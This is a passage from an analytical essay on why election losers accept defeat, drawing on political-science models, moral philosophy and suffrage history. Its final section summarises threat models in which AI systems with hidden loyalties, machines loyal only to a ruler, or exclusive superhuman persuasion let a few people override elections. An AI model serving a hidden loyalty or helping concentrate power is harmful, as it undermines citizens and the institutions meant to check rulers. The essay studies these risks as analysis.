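By the same arithmetic, an honest election can help a ruler. Suppose the citizen in the capital now starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that most people oppose him, and he wins an honest election by 60 to 40. If that result would occur 2% of the time when most people oppose him and half the time when they don't, her estimate drops to about 4%. She then won't march even if she trusts her neighbours completely. But if the ruler would have announced 60 to 40 however people voted, she learns nothing and her estimate stays at 50%.

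In Egorov and Sonin's model in *Elections in Non-Democracies* (2021), an autocrat knows how popular he is and the public doesn't. He can show his popularity by holding a fairly clean vote, in which he lets opponents run and limits fraud. After voting, citizens decide whether to protest, and they are more willing if they expect others to. Egorov and Sonin find that fair elections are less likely where the regime represses rival elites heavily, and more likely where protest is dangerous for ordinary citizens. When citizens are afraid to protest, an honest count is less risky for the ruler because a disappointing result is less likely to lead to protests. A ruler who persecutes rival politicians presumably has more to fear from losing to one of them.

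Political scientist Arturas Rozenas (2013) reaches a related conclusion with a model in which an election stabilises an autocrat only if he wins a high enough share of the vote and represses the opposition to the right degree. The more popular people expect the autocrat to be, the more repression is optimal. A possible explanation is that a narrow win would embarrass a ruler whom people believe to be very popular.

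The weakest part of these accounts is the assumption that the ruler knows something the public doesn't. In *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections*, Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen (2024) object that a dictator's popularity consists of citizens' own opinions, so it can't be his private information. They think he does know his strength, meaning his ability to coerce citizens and other elites. They also ask why fraud should be a sign of strength, as some scholars claim, if a weak and unpopular dictator could commit it too. The objection about popularity is strongest for rulers who have frightened everybody into lying to them. A ruler with competent private pollsters could easily know more about the national mood than any one citizen does, so the objection is weaker in that case.

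Leventoğlu and colleagues treat a ruler's strength and popularity separately, which also lets them explain why about a fifth of authoritarian regimes hold no elections. When people believe a ruler is popular but weak, and he really is weak, he has good reason not to let them check how popular he is. If he is secretly strong, he can risk an election, and holding one shows people that he isn't afraid of it. An election can also give a weak dictator a way out if it shows that he is too unpopular to fight for power.

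### How observers sharpen the signal

An opposition that has lost will often claim fraud whether or not there was any. In *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Hyde and Marinov (2014) argue that this leaves rulers in new democracies with little incentive to run clean elections, because they will face the same accusations anyway. Reports from reputable foreign observers can strengthen that incentive, because they help citizens coordinate against the regime if there was fraud and discredit what Hyde and Marinov call "sore loser" protests if there wasn't.

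Suppose the ruler in the capital announces that he has narrowly won, and the citizen again puts the chance that most people oppose him at 20%. The opposition alleges fraud, but it would have done so whether or not he had won, so her estimate stays at 20%. Observers are more reliable. Suppose they report serious fraud 80% of the time when the ruler really lost and 10% of the time when he really won. If they report fraud, her estimate rises to 67%, and she will march if she thinks there is at least an even chance that the willing opponents will turn out. If they approve the election, it falls to about 5%, and she stays at home whatever the opposition says. But if one mission condemns the election and a second, equally reliable and working independently, approves it, her estimate is 31%, slightly too low for her to march even if she were sure the willing opponents would turn out. Fearon also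 notes that as monitoring groups multiplied, they often sent confused signals, and that deciding whether an election was "free and fair" takes some judgement.

Little and colleagues get a similar effect in their model without assuming that cheating makes anyone angry. For a given official result, a report of more fraud means that the incumbent is less popular than she looks. The report matters most in close elections. After a landslide, people would have to hear of an enormous amount of fraud to change what they do. An informative report can also make the 50% rule enforceable where it wasn't before, because people then learn more from the count.

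Foreign pressure may explain why a ruler who plans to cheat would let observers in. According to the political science site Good Authority, foreign benefits increasingly depended on a country's being a democracy, so even leaders with no real commitment to democracy began inviting observers. As this became normal, foreign governments and organisations started punishing leaders who didn't invite them. If that is right, the signal depends partly on foreign pressure, and a ruler who doesn't need foreign approval can keep observers out.

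### What the crowd must still be able to do

The forecast view depends on the vote count measuring fighting strength, and professional armies and better weapons make it a poor measure. The signal view doesn't depend on this. Even if the 40% who voted for the ruler owned every tank in the country, his opponents would learn from a 60 to 40 result that there are many of them and that the others know it. If 50,000 people on the streets are enough to make him leave, perhaps because soldiers won't fire on them or the city stops working, it doesn't matter that they would lose a battle. Voters don't have to resemble fighters either, although Little and colleagues point out that the signal gets noisier when those who vote differ from those who might protest.

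One difficulty for the signal view is that the losing side could protest too. Protesters are usually a tiny part of the population. Little and colleagues note that even high estimates for the Russian protests of 2011 and 2012, of 250,000 to 300,000 people, come to less than 1% of the country. A party with 40% of the vote could easily supply that many. In the signal view, the winners have the advantage because their supporters expect each other to turn out if the loser stays in office, while the loser's supporters have no such cue. This is plausible when everybody accepts the count, but much less so when the loser has spent months telling supporters that the vote would be stolen, because that gives them a cue too.

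It also means that the power to enforce a result comes from what people expect, and they could in principle expect something other than majority rule. Little and colleagues concede that citizens could coordinate on almost any public event. They favour the legal threshold because it is more natural to act together against someone who is breaking the law, and because majority rule tends to put popular leaders in office without anyone having to protest.

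Whatever rule people coordinate on, it works only if a crowd can remove the ruler. If that took 150,000 people in the capital instead of 50,000, all 60,000 willing opponents together would fail, so the citizen would stay home after the 60 to 40 result, as she did before the election. Even a 90 to 10 result would produce only 90,000 willing opponents. Fearon's bargain also breaks down if no number of protesters is enough, as might happen with automated force. The ruler gave up 90 out of 100 only because he would otherwise lose office. If he can't lose it, he can keep all 100 every period and has no reason to hold an election.

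## Elections as turn-taking between rivals for power

Peter Mutharika lost Malawi's presidency in 2020 and won it back in 2025, so waiting five years turned out to be a good alternative to fighting. In the turn-taking view, the losing party accepts defeat because it may win next time, and the winning party holds the next election because its rivals would otherwise fight. The peace doesn't depend on mass protest or on whether ordinary voters could win a war. If this is right, elections could last even where no crowd is large enough to remove the ruler.

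### Choosing rulers with a coin

Przeworski makes the argument with an example that has no voters. A country chooses its government by tossing a coin, not necessarily a fair one. The incumbents stay if it lands heads and leave if it lands tails. The winners occupy the presidential palace and may take as much for themselves and their supporters as the constitution allows, but they have to toss the same coin again when their term ends. The losers stay out of the palace and accept what is left.

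If a country chose its rulers by tossing a coin, people couldn't use the toss to reward good government or punish bad, and they wouldn't learn from it how many supporters each side had. If that country stayed at peace, it must be because both sides expected to take turns in power.

In the short run, the losers would gain by rebelling and the winners would gain by ending the tosses, but each side also considers later terms. Let D be the value a side expects if the tosses continue, which is its share this term plus what it expects from later terms at the coin's odds. Let R be the value it expects from a violent conflict. Przeworski's condition is that D must be greater than R for both the current winners and the current losers. If the two sides could fight equally well, the condition is harder to meet for the losers, because their share this term is smaller.

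The two conditions depend on each other. The winners toss again only if they expect the losers to comply, and the losers comply only if they expect another toss. A party that believes it has lost the final election expects no later terms in office, so its D shrinks to the leftovers.

Fighting strength still matters here, because R depends on it. In Fearon's version of the argument, which counts the rivals' own forces but no longer the crowd, the rich and the poor will both accept elections only if each side's chance of winning an election is close enough to its chance of winning by force. The more a fight would destroy, the larger the gap can be. If a fight would destroy a fifth of everything worth having and the rich would win it 80% of the time, they accept elections only if they expect to win at least 64% of them.

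Przeworski also lets incumbents change the coin's odds and their own share while in office. They may still hold back because taking everything would provoke a rebellion, but only if a rebellion would hurt both sides badly enough.

Some of his evidence fits the view. He reports that democracies are most stable when the head of government changes more than once every five years but less than once every two. Parliamentary democracies have an expected life of 72 years and presidential ones 21. He thinks this is probably because sitting presidents rarely lose. Two out of three who run again win, and most leave only because of term limits. But stability could also cause turnover, since governments will also change regularly where losers concede for some other reason.

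Term limits also pose a problem for the theory. A president who can't run again has no next turn, so the theory works only if he cares about his party's chances. The rivals taking turns must therefore be organisations that outlast their leaders.

### Why a fixed division would not hold

If both sides know roughly how a fight would end, they could write the result into a contract instead of tossing a coin for power. The side that would win 60% of the spoils would get 60% of the budget every year, the other would get 40%, and one of them would run the government permanently. Przeworski raises this possibility himself and answers that nobody can write a contract covering every situation, and whoever runs the government decides whatever the contract leaves open. He calls this power "residual control".

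Suppose the two parties sign their 60/40 contract, and then a company finds gas offshore, the police need a new commander and an epidemic gives the government a reason to ban meetings. The permanent ruler decides what to do in each case, and each decision can leave his rivals a little weaker. After ten years they would win less in a fight than when they signed, so he has no reason to keep paying them 40%. Nobody could hold him to a promise not to use his power this way. Przeworski concludes that rivals who want to avoid violence write down what they can specify and take turns deciding the rest.

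Fearon objects that this kind of alternation makes sense only when the benefits of office can't be divided. If they can, two sides that dislike risk would both prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble. One side could govern, with both understanding that breaking the bargain means a return to fighting. In a footnote he considers the argument about residual control, but he replies only that elections are "bizarrely elaborate" if all they do is randomise. That is a good objection to using elections to randomise, but it doesn't show that a permanent ruler could keep his promises.

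A more serious problem is that one term may be enough for a government to keep itself in power. In four years it can rewrite the electoral law, appoint friendly judges and help its friends buy newspapers. Taking turns in office protects the losers only if they can still resist the government when its term ends.

### Why ask voters at all

On this account, a coin toss seems to work as well as an election. Fearon thinks it would work better, because the parties could set the coin's odds to match each side's odds of winning a fight, whereas an election may give one side odds it won't accept. A coin toss would also be much cheaper, yet countries hold elections instead.

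Przeworski answers that voting, unlike tossing a coin, is a way of "flexing muscles". His argument borrows from the forecast view and has the same weakness where armies are professional, though a vote still shows who is angry and about what.

The economists Chris Bidner, Patrick Francois and Francesco Trebbi give a different answer in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*. Their model has a leader and one rival inside the regime, called the insider. The leader can share some benefits of office, such as money and jobs, but not others, such as status and the final say. In each period the leader offers the insider a share. The insider either accepts it or attempts a coup, which kills the leader if it succeeds and the insider if it fails. If there is no coup, the country votes, and the leader decides whether to respect the result.

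The citizens only vote; they never rebel. They are mostly indifferent between the candidates, because neither will do anything for them. But they fear one rare type of leader, the totalitarian, who never leaves voluntarily and might harm them in a purge. When a leader loses an election he was expected to respect and stays anyway, they conclude that he is totalitarian and stop voting for him.

It isn't obvious why the insider's threat of coups should worry a leader who has just ignored an election. Suppose first that the two rivals decide who rules by tossing a coin, and the leader ignores the toss when he loses. A coup might kill the insider. The leader can propose that they go back to tossing the coin instead, and both would be better off. So the threat was never very credible, and the leader knew that before he broke the rule.

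An electorate has an advantage over a coin because voters turn against a leader who ignores a defeat. He can't make the insider the same offer, since he would never win another election after stepping down. The insider knows he will therefore never step down, and has little to gain by waiting. So the insider attempts a coup, as does any successor to the insider, until the leader is gone. A leader who foresees this leaves after his first defeat.

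Bidner and colleagues also prove that simple ways of sharing power without elections have one of two problems. Either the rivals would be tempted to forgive violations, or later members of the elite would need to know why each past coup happened, so that they could tell a justified coup from a power grab.

Their explanation depends on voters turning against a leader who won't leave office. The model allows for loyal partisans, but only voters who might switch sides affect the result. In *Professor Przeworski*, an interview with Selcuk Gultasli, Przeworski cites research by the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik on how readily voters forgive violations of democratic rules. As he recalls it, only about 6% of Americans would tolerate no violation, whatever they got in return. He adds that people strongly oppose giving up democracy altogether, and staying in office after losing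 an election comes close to that, so voters may be less forgiving of it. But a leader who expects forgiveness could plausibly offer to go back to taking turns.

### How well each rival must be able to fight

Putting invented figures into the model's equations shows how it works. Suppose office is worth 10 per period, and none of that can be handed over to a rival. Everyone has a 10% chance of dying of natural causes each period, incumbents win half their elections, and half of all coups succeed. Under democracy, holding office is then worth 55 in total and being in opposition is worth 45, because the opposition can expect to hold office later. A leader who loses an election and refuses to leave faces a coup every period, so staying is worth only 18. He leaves because going into opposition is worth more.

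The model assumes that every insider's coup has the same chance of success, whoever is in power, so commanding the army gives a leader no extra protection. An earlier version of *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* also assumes that opportunities for coups are the same in democracies and autocracies. Bidner and colleagues write that none of their results depend on elite members being alike, but they discuss unequal rivals only briefly and informally. They concede that a strong leader facing a weak rival has less reason to respect elections, because a weak rival is easier to buy off.

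Large inequalities are worse. With the same figures, an insider whose chance of carrying out a successful coup is less than about 43% would rather wait for the leader to die than risk his own life. The leader is no longer in danger, so staying is worth 100 to him and leaving is worth 45, and he stays. The voters disapprove of him as much as before, but their disapproval no longer affects his decision.

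Wealth can also protect a leader from coups. If coups succeed half the time, as in the first example, elections last only if no more than about 6.5% of the value of office can be handed over. Above that, a defeated leader can pay his rival enough to prevent coups. Bidner and colleagues connect this to oil-rich autocracies such as Gabon. Surprisingly, elections are easier to sustain when incumbents have a larger advantage. If incumbents win 80% of elections instead of 50%, the limit rises to about 17%, because winning office by a coup is then worth more, which makes the threat of a coup more convincing. Fearon's published model has the opposite result, because the public's willingness to rebel there doesn't depend on how often incumbents win.

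The turn-taking view therefore requires at least two organised rivals, each able to do the other serious damage if shut out of power. A rival might do this through sympathetic officers, a region it controls or a union that can stop the trains. Each party also needs enough discipline to keep its side of the bargain, since a concession is worth little to the winner if the loser's followers riot anyway. If only one side can do serious damage, the weaker side may still wait for its turn, but the stronger side has no reason to give it one.

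### Does the evidence favour rivals over crowds?

Bidner and colleagues argue that citizens who are too weak to win a free press are probably too weak to enforce an election. They find many countries that hold competitive elections but give ordinary people little other influence. Since 1945, 92% of these regimes have remained in that category from one year to the next. They also find only slightly more unrest before countries become democratic than afterwards.

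This is a difficulty for the signal view, but people can act together more easily against a cancelled election than against the gradual harassment of journalists. The same citizens could therefore be strong enough to stop the first and not the second. These regimes also last only nine years on average, compared with 24 for fuller democracies, and are about twice as likely to become non-democratic as fully democratic, which counts against the power of elite bargains.

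Przeworski now thinks the threat of mass protest can help make losers accept election results. In *Adam Przeworski Asks Who Decides What is Democratic* (2025), an interview on the podcast Democracy Paradox, he cites Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who lost a provincial election, promised to win next time and did. Przeworski isn't sure that Milei is a democrat, but thinks a million people would have taken to the streets if he had tried to resist the result. In Sweden and Costa Rica, he says, people never take to the streets and democracy works for other reasons. Swedes credit their values, but he doesn't believe that explanation. Turn-taking would be a natural explanation there, though the lack of protests doesn't show that nobody would protest against a stolen election.

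### How durable he thinks elections are

In earlier work quoted in Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses*, Przeworski described democracy as consolidated when all the losers want is to "try again within the same conditions under which they lost". He still relies on this hope in recent interviews. He told Democracy Paradox that elections offer a "siren song", because most people are disappointed with the result or with the government and expect to do better next time. Losers have to wait, he said, "as long as we have a chance".

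He thinks most democracies still give losers that chance. In the interview with Gultasli, he says there is no worldwide crisis of democracy, and points out that governments which had tilted the rules in their own favour have lost elections in Poland and Hungary. He also says that coups against democracies have almost disappeared since about 2000, with Thailand the only case. That count leaves out Mali, where soldiers overthrew an elected president in 2012. On the turn-taking view, coups may have become rarer because the threat of force is so credible that nobody tests it, or because rivals have lost the ability to carry it out.

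Przeworski makes an exception for the United States, where he says democracy is "truly in danger". Even so, in his July post *Midterms* (Przeworski, 2026), he treated the coming congressional elections as ones the governing party could lose. He saw no predictable effect from President Trump's attempts to change the rules, and asked whether a party with about 40% support could win.

The hope of a next turn can also keep an opposition waiting too long. Przeworski told Gultasli that people who protest against a government that has just won an election look undemocratic themselves. But if they wait until the threat is obvious, the government may already be strong enough to repress them. He thinks this happened in Venezuela and Turkey. In Hungary, though, the opposition waited 16 years and won.

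## The view that elections never rested on force

In the forecast, signal and turn-taking views, a defeated ruler leaves because of what would happen to him if he stayed. He might lose a war, face mass protests or give up his chance to return to office. Some theorists think these views omit the main reason, which is that the losers have a duty to give way. They argue that a vote count couldn't create that duty if it only measured strength.

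Jean-Jacques Rousseau made this objection in the eighteenth century, in *The Social Contract*. He wrote that yielding to force is "an act of necessity, not of will", or at most of prudence, and asked in what sense it could be a duty. He added that if force creates right, the right changes hands whenever the force does. Suppose Mutharika's 63% in Malawi gave him a right to govern only because his supporters would win a fight. He would then have lost that right if a tank regiment had gone over to Chakwera the next morning, even though nobody had changed their vote. Few people would accept that, even if they expected the regiment to win.

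A loser who yields only out of prudence also owes the winner nothing more, and his motive to obey may not last. He can cheat on his taxes when no inspector is looking, and he can plan a coup for when the odds improve.

### Two reasons for accepting a lost vote

People haven't always accepted being outvoted. One contrary vote could block a decision in the old Polish parliament, and medieval English noblemen who had opposed a tax often refused to pay it. The German sociologist Georg Simmel, who died in 1918, pointed out in *The Sociology of Georg Simmel* (English collection, 1950) that requiring unanimity doesn't protect everybody's freedom, because a single objector can force the existing arrangement on all the others. Until 1592 any one member could stop the parliament of Aragon from deciding anything, which the Spanish kings found very convenient.

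Simmel thought a minority could submit to a majority for two different reasons. One is that the many are stronger than the few. In that case the voters are two separate camps, and the vote is "a projection of real forces" that shows the smaller camp that resistance would fail. He compared this kind of vote to diplomacy between states that would rather not go to war. James Fitzjames Stephen gave the same account of parliament in less neutral language.

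Or the minority may submit because both sides belong to one group with a will of its own, and the vote is a way of finding out what that will is. The majority then speaks for everyone, including the people it outvoted, who are following their own group's decision instead of giving in to an opponent. Unlike a beaten enemy, who only has to stop fighting, they have to help carry out the decision, and Simmel noted that they even share responsibility for it.

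It matters which reason applies, because a vote that measures strength can settle a dispute between camps with nothing in common, but a vote that expresses a group's will works only if the voters form a group. Simmel's example is the Dutch city of Leiden. Under its law of 1266, eight jurors decided court cases by simple majority, because they only had to apply existing law. All eight had to agree to admit an outsider to the city, because admission affected the citizens' many conflicting interests and there was no common will for a majority to discover. Simmel also cited an expert on English trade unions, who thought that federated unions could decide by majority only while their interests were much the same, and that outvoted unions would leave if those interests really diverged.

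Simmel didn't find the idea of a group will very secure, because it assumes that the larger number knows what the group wants. He called this assumption "an entirely undemonstrable dogma". When church councils began to settle Christian doctrine by majority vote, he wrote, people had to assume that God was always with the majority. Without some such belief, the only reasons left to follow the majority are that people have to act somehow and that there is even less reason to trust the minority, which he thought a rather weak foundation.

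In *The Conditions for Majoritarian Obligation*, Urfalino says that Simmel never answered his own question of why the minority should submit. Urfalino answers that it should submit under three conditions: the voters must form a body that decides as a body, they must deliberate before they count votes, and the issue must not threaten the members' attachment to that body.

Urfalino's main case is a dispute at the University of California. In August 1950 its governing board, the Regents, voted 12 to 10 to dismiss 31 professors who had refused to swear that they weren't Communists. In July the board had voted 10 to 9 the other way. The result depended on who turned up, and by August one regent said that whether the professors were Communists was now secondary. The medieval historian Ernst Kantorowicz, who had refused the oath, argued that such a divided board had no right to demand conformity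 with the views of about half its members. If a vote only shows who has power, he had no grounds for complaint, since the Regents had the power to dismiss professors and used it. Urfalino says the board had become the arena for a "numerical power struggle", which is close to what Simmel meant by two camps. So even a body with a long common history can stop deciding as one group when its members disagree about what the group is.

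### Equal standing and Kelsen's warning

The argument from equality doesn't rely on the idea of a group will. Each person's judgement should count the same because each has an equal claim to a say in how everyone is governed. A minority that overturns an honest count treats its own judgement as worth more than other people's. That is wrong whether or not the minority is armed, so the duty to accept the result doesn't depend on who controls the weapons.

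Majority rule seems to fit this idea well. Lagerspetz writes in *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision* that majority rule treats all options alike and all groups of voters alike, and always produces a decision unless there is a tie. A two-thirds rule doesn't treat the options alike. If 66 voters in a hundred want to change a law and 34 don't, the law stays, so a vote to keep it counts almost twice as much as a vote to change it.

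The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen defended majority rule, but in a passage that Przeworski quotes, he warned that nobody can deduce that the majority's will should prevail from the purely negative assumption that no individual counts more than any other. Przeworski's coin toss shows why. A coin treats all options and all voters alike and always produces a decision. So does the absurd rule that the side with fewer votes wins. Ruling out both requires the further assumption that votes decide the outcome and that an extra vote for an option helps it. This is a very reasonable assumption about what votes are for, but it does not follow from equality.

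Kelsen filled the gap with an argument about freedom, which Lagerspetz considers more fruitful than Kelsen's attempt to base democracy on the idea that all values are relative. In Kelsen's sense, people are free when they live under rules they agree with. Not everybody can, so the best a society can do is keep the number of people living under rules they reject as small as possible. Suppose 60 people in a hundred want a new law and 40 oppose it. Majority rule passes the law and leaves 40 people under a rule they reject. A two-thirds rule blocks it and leaves 60 under the old rule they wanted to change, while a coin toss would leave 50 on average under a rule they reject.

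However, the same 40 people may lose every time. The number of frustrated people is still as small as possible, but those 40 have very little freedom. Lagerspetz thinks this problem of permanent minorities is the only serious objection among those he examines. A permanent minority also has the least reason to wait for its next turn in office, so the moral argument and the turn-taking argument are weakest for the same people.

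Rousseau reconciled the outvoted citizen to the result differently. He thought that when the vote goes against her, she learns that she was wrong about the general will. Lagerspetz explains that Kelsen saw a hidden authoritarianism in this, because it implies that anyone who still opposes the decision is unreasonable. But a citizen can believe that the government should carry out the winning policy and also that the policy is bad. Elections depend on people who believe both, because if everyone who lost changed their mind, there would be no opposition to vote for next time.

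### Votes for women as a test case

Opponents of women's suffrage used the idea that elections rest on force to argue that women shouldn't vote. Their slogan was that a ballot needs a bullet behind it. American Heritage's *The Burden of the Ballot* (2024) traces the argument to the newspaper editor Horace Greeley, who was answering the suffrage campaigner Susan B. Anthony. The National Association Opposed to Woman Suffrage, an organisation of American women, gave "The basis of government is force" as the first reason in its leaflet *Some Reasons Why We Oppose Votes for Women*. The leaflet also argued that most women would vote irresponsibly because they didn't have to help enforce the law.

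In *The Unexpurgated Case Against Woman Suffrage*, the British doctor Almroth Wright (1913) developed the argument more fully, writing that a woman's vote "would not represent physical force". He thought that giving the vote to more men made laws harder to resist, but that giving it to any women weakened the force behind them. Above all, he predicted that losers would challenge every result, because nobody could tell whether the winning majority could enforce its will or depended on women's votes.

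A hypothetical vote illustrates his worry. In a town of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 900 women and 200 men vote to close the pubs. The measure passes by 1,100 to 900, although the men oppose it by 800 to 200. If only the men would fight, the side that won the vote would lose a fight, but because the ballot is secret, nobody can be sure that this is the case.

If the purpose of a vote is to forecast a fight between civilians, this is a fair inference, but it also applies to many men. Wright complained about parties that brought "senile, infirm, and bedridden men" to the polls in close elections. His rule, applied consistently, would take away these men's votes and perhaps give soldiers extra ones. Most people who like the slogan about counting heads would surely reject this, which suggests that they value voting for some other reason too.

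In *Anti-Suffragist Anxieties*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell answered a similar argument from a 1909 book by the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey. Russell argued that the force that matters is the power to put an army in the field, which has little to do with physical strength. He said the richer third of the country could hire mercenaries and annihilate the poorer two-thirds. If only those who could win a war should vote, he argued, Parliament should never have given the vote to working men, yet they had it and there was no civil war.

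Russell's explanation was that both classes hold back. The poor moderate the burdens they put on the rich "rather than plunge the nation into civil war", and the rich do no more than write to the newspapers and give less to charity. This concedes more to the other side than he seems to have intended, because a majority that asks for less because it fears a war is behaving as Przeworski says winners learn to behave from elections. Russell showed that the poor can vote without being stronger than the rich, but he didn't show that force had no influence on what they voted for.

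Russell's better reply is that it would be "quite as true to say that force is based on government". He argued that armed resistance to the executive can hardly ever succeed. The men who want to keep the pubs open may outnumber the women and be able to beat them in a brawl, but they would have to fight the police. The police take orders from whoever holds office, and women's votes help decide who that is. He added that weakness is a reason for having a vote, because the strong will have plenty of influence anyway. He also doubted that men and women would ever form opposing camps, since they need each other every day.

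Women already voted in some countries by then, and Russell noticed that Dicey hadn't pointed to any harm there. Wright dismissed Australia and New Zealand because women's share in government was too unreal there to matter. The suffrage opponents' leaflet did offer evidence from Colorado, complaining that after seventeen years of women voting, public morals were no better than in states where only men voted, and elections had become more expensive. American Heritage reports that opponents also enjoyed pointing out how many saloons remained in California, where women could vote. They were complaining that women's votes had changed too little. If men had been openly defying laws passed by women, these campaigners would have had every reason to mention it. A short leaflet is not a study of law enforcement, but the omission is fairly good evidence that this wasn't happening, because the campaigners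 wanted to find trouble.

The nearest thing to the predicted disaster was national Prohibition in the United States, which people defied on a huge scale. But the states ratified it in January 1919, more than a year before the constitutional amendment that gave women the vote nationwide. Men didn't overthrow the government over it, and voters of both sexes elected the politicians who repealed it in 1933.

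This history refutes Wright's prediction but is weaker evidence against the forecast view itself. Russell had expected women to divide between the existing parties much as men did, and for the most part they did. If 55% of men and 55% of women vote for the same party, adding the women's votes doubles the totals and leaves the forecast unchanged. Nobody has really tested a long series of elections in which most men vote one way, most women vote the other, and the women's side wins.

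### What a duty can do against an army

A defender of the force account can accept nearly all of this and still ask why it would make an armed loser leave. Equal standing may give the winner every right to the office, but the loser's duty to leave doesn't give anyone the strength to enforce it, just as strength doesn't create a duty in Rousseau's distinction. Przeworski goes further and doubts that voting creates the duty at all.

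With the earlier figures, only a strong conscience would make a ruler give up power. If his army would win 95% of the time and a fight would do 20 worth of damage, fighting is worth 75 to him, against 30 for living under his rivals. He leaves out of duty only if overturning an honest election would trouble him by more than 45, almost half of the 100 that the government is worth to him. Some rulers have consciences that strong, but people designing a constitution can't assume that every ruler will.

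Other people's consciences can change a ruler's calculation more easily than his own can. Suppose enough officers think the winner of the election is entitled to give them orders, and refuse to fight. If that cuts the ruler's chance of winning from 95% to 45%, fighting is worth only 25 and he is better off leaving, even if he has no scruples. Rousseau opens his chapter on the right of the strongest by saying that nobody is strong enough to stay master forever "unless he transforms strength into right, and obedience into duty". This is a claim about how power works as well as about morals. Moral reasons fail to move many armed losers, as the objection says, but they can move the people who carry the losers' weapons.

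This sense of duty has much the same limits as the moral argument. Officers feel it only toward a result they believe, so a ruler who persuades them that the vote was stolen can use it for himself. It also depends on their seeing the country as one body. An officer from a region that wants to secede may feel that the majority outvoting his people isn't his majority. And an officer may sincerely think that his duty is to protect the nation from the winner. Even Kelsen seems not to have relied on duty alone. In Przeworski's reading (*Kelsen and Schumpeter on Democracy*, 2022), both theorists understood that limits on a majority have to be self-enforcing.

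Still, a colonel who wants to obey the stronger side has to know which side that is, and that depends partly on what he and the other colonels do. They are in the same position as the thirty soldiers ordered to clear the square. If they all believe that the lawful winner should command them, and know that the others believe it too, they don't have to guess which side the others will obey.

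## The view that automated force removes the reason to hold elections

Colonels' beliefs matter to a ruler only if the ruler needs colonels. Several writers now argue that rulers may stop needing them, along with the soldiers, clerks and informers under them. In their account, rulers had to rely on many people to use force, so those people could stop a ruler by refusing to obey. Machines that obey a few people would end that power. A ruler would then have no reason to leave after losing an election, and little reason to hold one.

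The argument is mainly about replacing soldiers who can refuse orders, rather than about better weapons. Tanks and aircraft long ago made the vote count a poor forecast of who would win a fight, but they still needed crews. Suppose an officer orders 30 soldiers to clear a square, and the operation fails if 10 refuse. If he replaces 12 of them with machines that always obey, 10 refusals will still stop him, but they have to come from 18 people instead of 30. If he replaces 21, he can go ahead even if all 9 remaining soldiers refuse, so the soldiers lose their veto while almost a third of the platoon is still human.

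### Refusal and strikes

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), part of a campaign against autonomous weapons, contains an early statement of the point about soldiers. It called such weapons "perfect tools of repression" for autocrats. It argued that even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, whereas robots wouldn't identify with their victims, so the leader could stop worrying about a rebellion. The passage gives no cases, and soldiers have often fired on crowds. But a ruler who can't be sure that his soldiers will fire has to allow for refusal, and the machines would remove that uncertainty.

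Armed machines could also deter people from protesting. Human Rights Watch, in a later report quoted by Common Dreams, expects them to frighten protesters. For the citizen in the capital, a successful protest was worth 2 and a failed one −1. If armed drones lower the value of a failed protest to −4, she needs a chance of success above two thirds instead of one third. After the 60 to 40 result, she would march only if she thought it at least 77% likely that the other willing opponents would turn out, up from 39%.

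Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, extended the argument from soldiers to workers. He started from the view of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from what voters want and more to fear from a revolt. Industrialisation brought about both conditions, because a car factory is harder to divide among the poor than a landed estate, and people in cities can form a threatening crowd more easily than scattered farmers. Garfinkel thinks full automation would reverse this. Nobody could put pressure on the elite by striking or resisting conscription, and machines might put down protests better than people do. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, since a large class living on welfare payments might vote for radical redistribution.

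He also points out that states have existed for about five thousand years, while democracy has been common for only about two hundred. He would bet against democracy lasting, though he thinks nobody can be confident about it. The long record is also a problem for the argument, because pharaohs and kings needed soldiers and farm workers too, and they held no elections. Needing many people's help is therefore not enough to produce elections, and at most it is necessary for them to last.

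### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed version of the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They identify three dangers from AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. They wrote that these abilities were far beyond the systems of April 2025 but might plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

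The most direct danger to elections is that institutions will replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to the person at the top. A president's officers may refuse an illegal order, but a system designed to put his commands first won't. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because armies and courts will want machines that obey the law. But it expects pressure for loyal systems from leaders who already have command, and from wars or crises in which armies buy quickly. Loyal software could also replace the staff of an electoral commission, who are there partly to check the ruler, and his defeat might then never be announced.

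AI systems could also have secret loyalties, seeming to serve the army or the law while really serving somebody else. Winning an election would then no longer bring control of the armed forces. The loser could leave office and the winner could be sworn in as commander-in-chief, while the weapons obeyed a third person.

The remaining danger is that a few people have sole use of the most capable systems. This could affect an election before anybody votes. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a head of state with exclusive access to superhuman political strategists wins landslides through targeted messages. Even if officials counted the votes honestly, the result would reflect his machines' skill at persuasion as much as what people wanted beforehand, and his opponents would conclude from it that they are few and isolated.

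Forethought adds that a new ruler could replace strikers with AI workers, so that strikes and civil disobedience would no longer do much damage. The defeated ruler with a 95% chance of winning a fight left office only because unrest would have done damage worth 70. If machines neither desert nor strike and the damage falls to 15, he stays, because fighting is now worth 80 to him and leaving is worth 30, even though his chance of winning is the same.

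### Is automated work a bigger threat than automated weapons?

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why democracies arose and lasted, then asked which of those causes automation would weaken. He concluded that automated labour and rising inequality threaten democracy most, with automated armies and cheaper repression as secondary, contributing causes.

He gives labour this place because elites have tolerated voters partly for economic reasons. They needed educated workers, and a large middle class made redistribution less frightening. If machines do the work, giving everybody a vote could have only disadvantages for elites. He compares the likely outcome to the Gulf states, where rulers provide services to keep the population content. On his military path, rulers could detect and suppress revolts more easily, and they would no longer need citizens as recruits,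 so they would lose a reason they once had to grant votes. He doubts that rulers' fear of their citizens was the main force behind the rise of democracy, which probably explains why he doesn't rank that path higher.

Von Knebel also expects autocrats to get better at processing information. The Soviet Union couldn't process enough of it to plan its economy well, but AI might let a central government do so. This would weaken another reason for holding elections, because rulers have used them to find out who is angry and about what.

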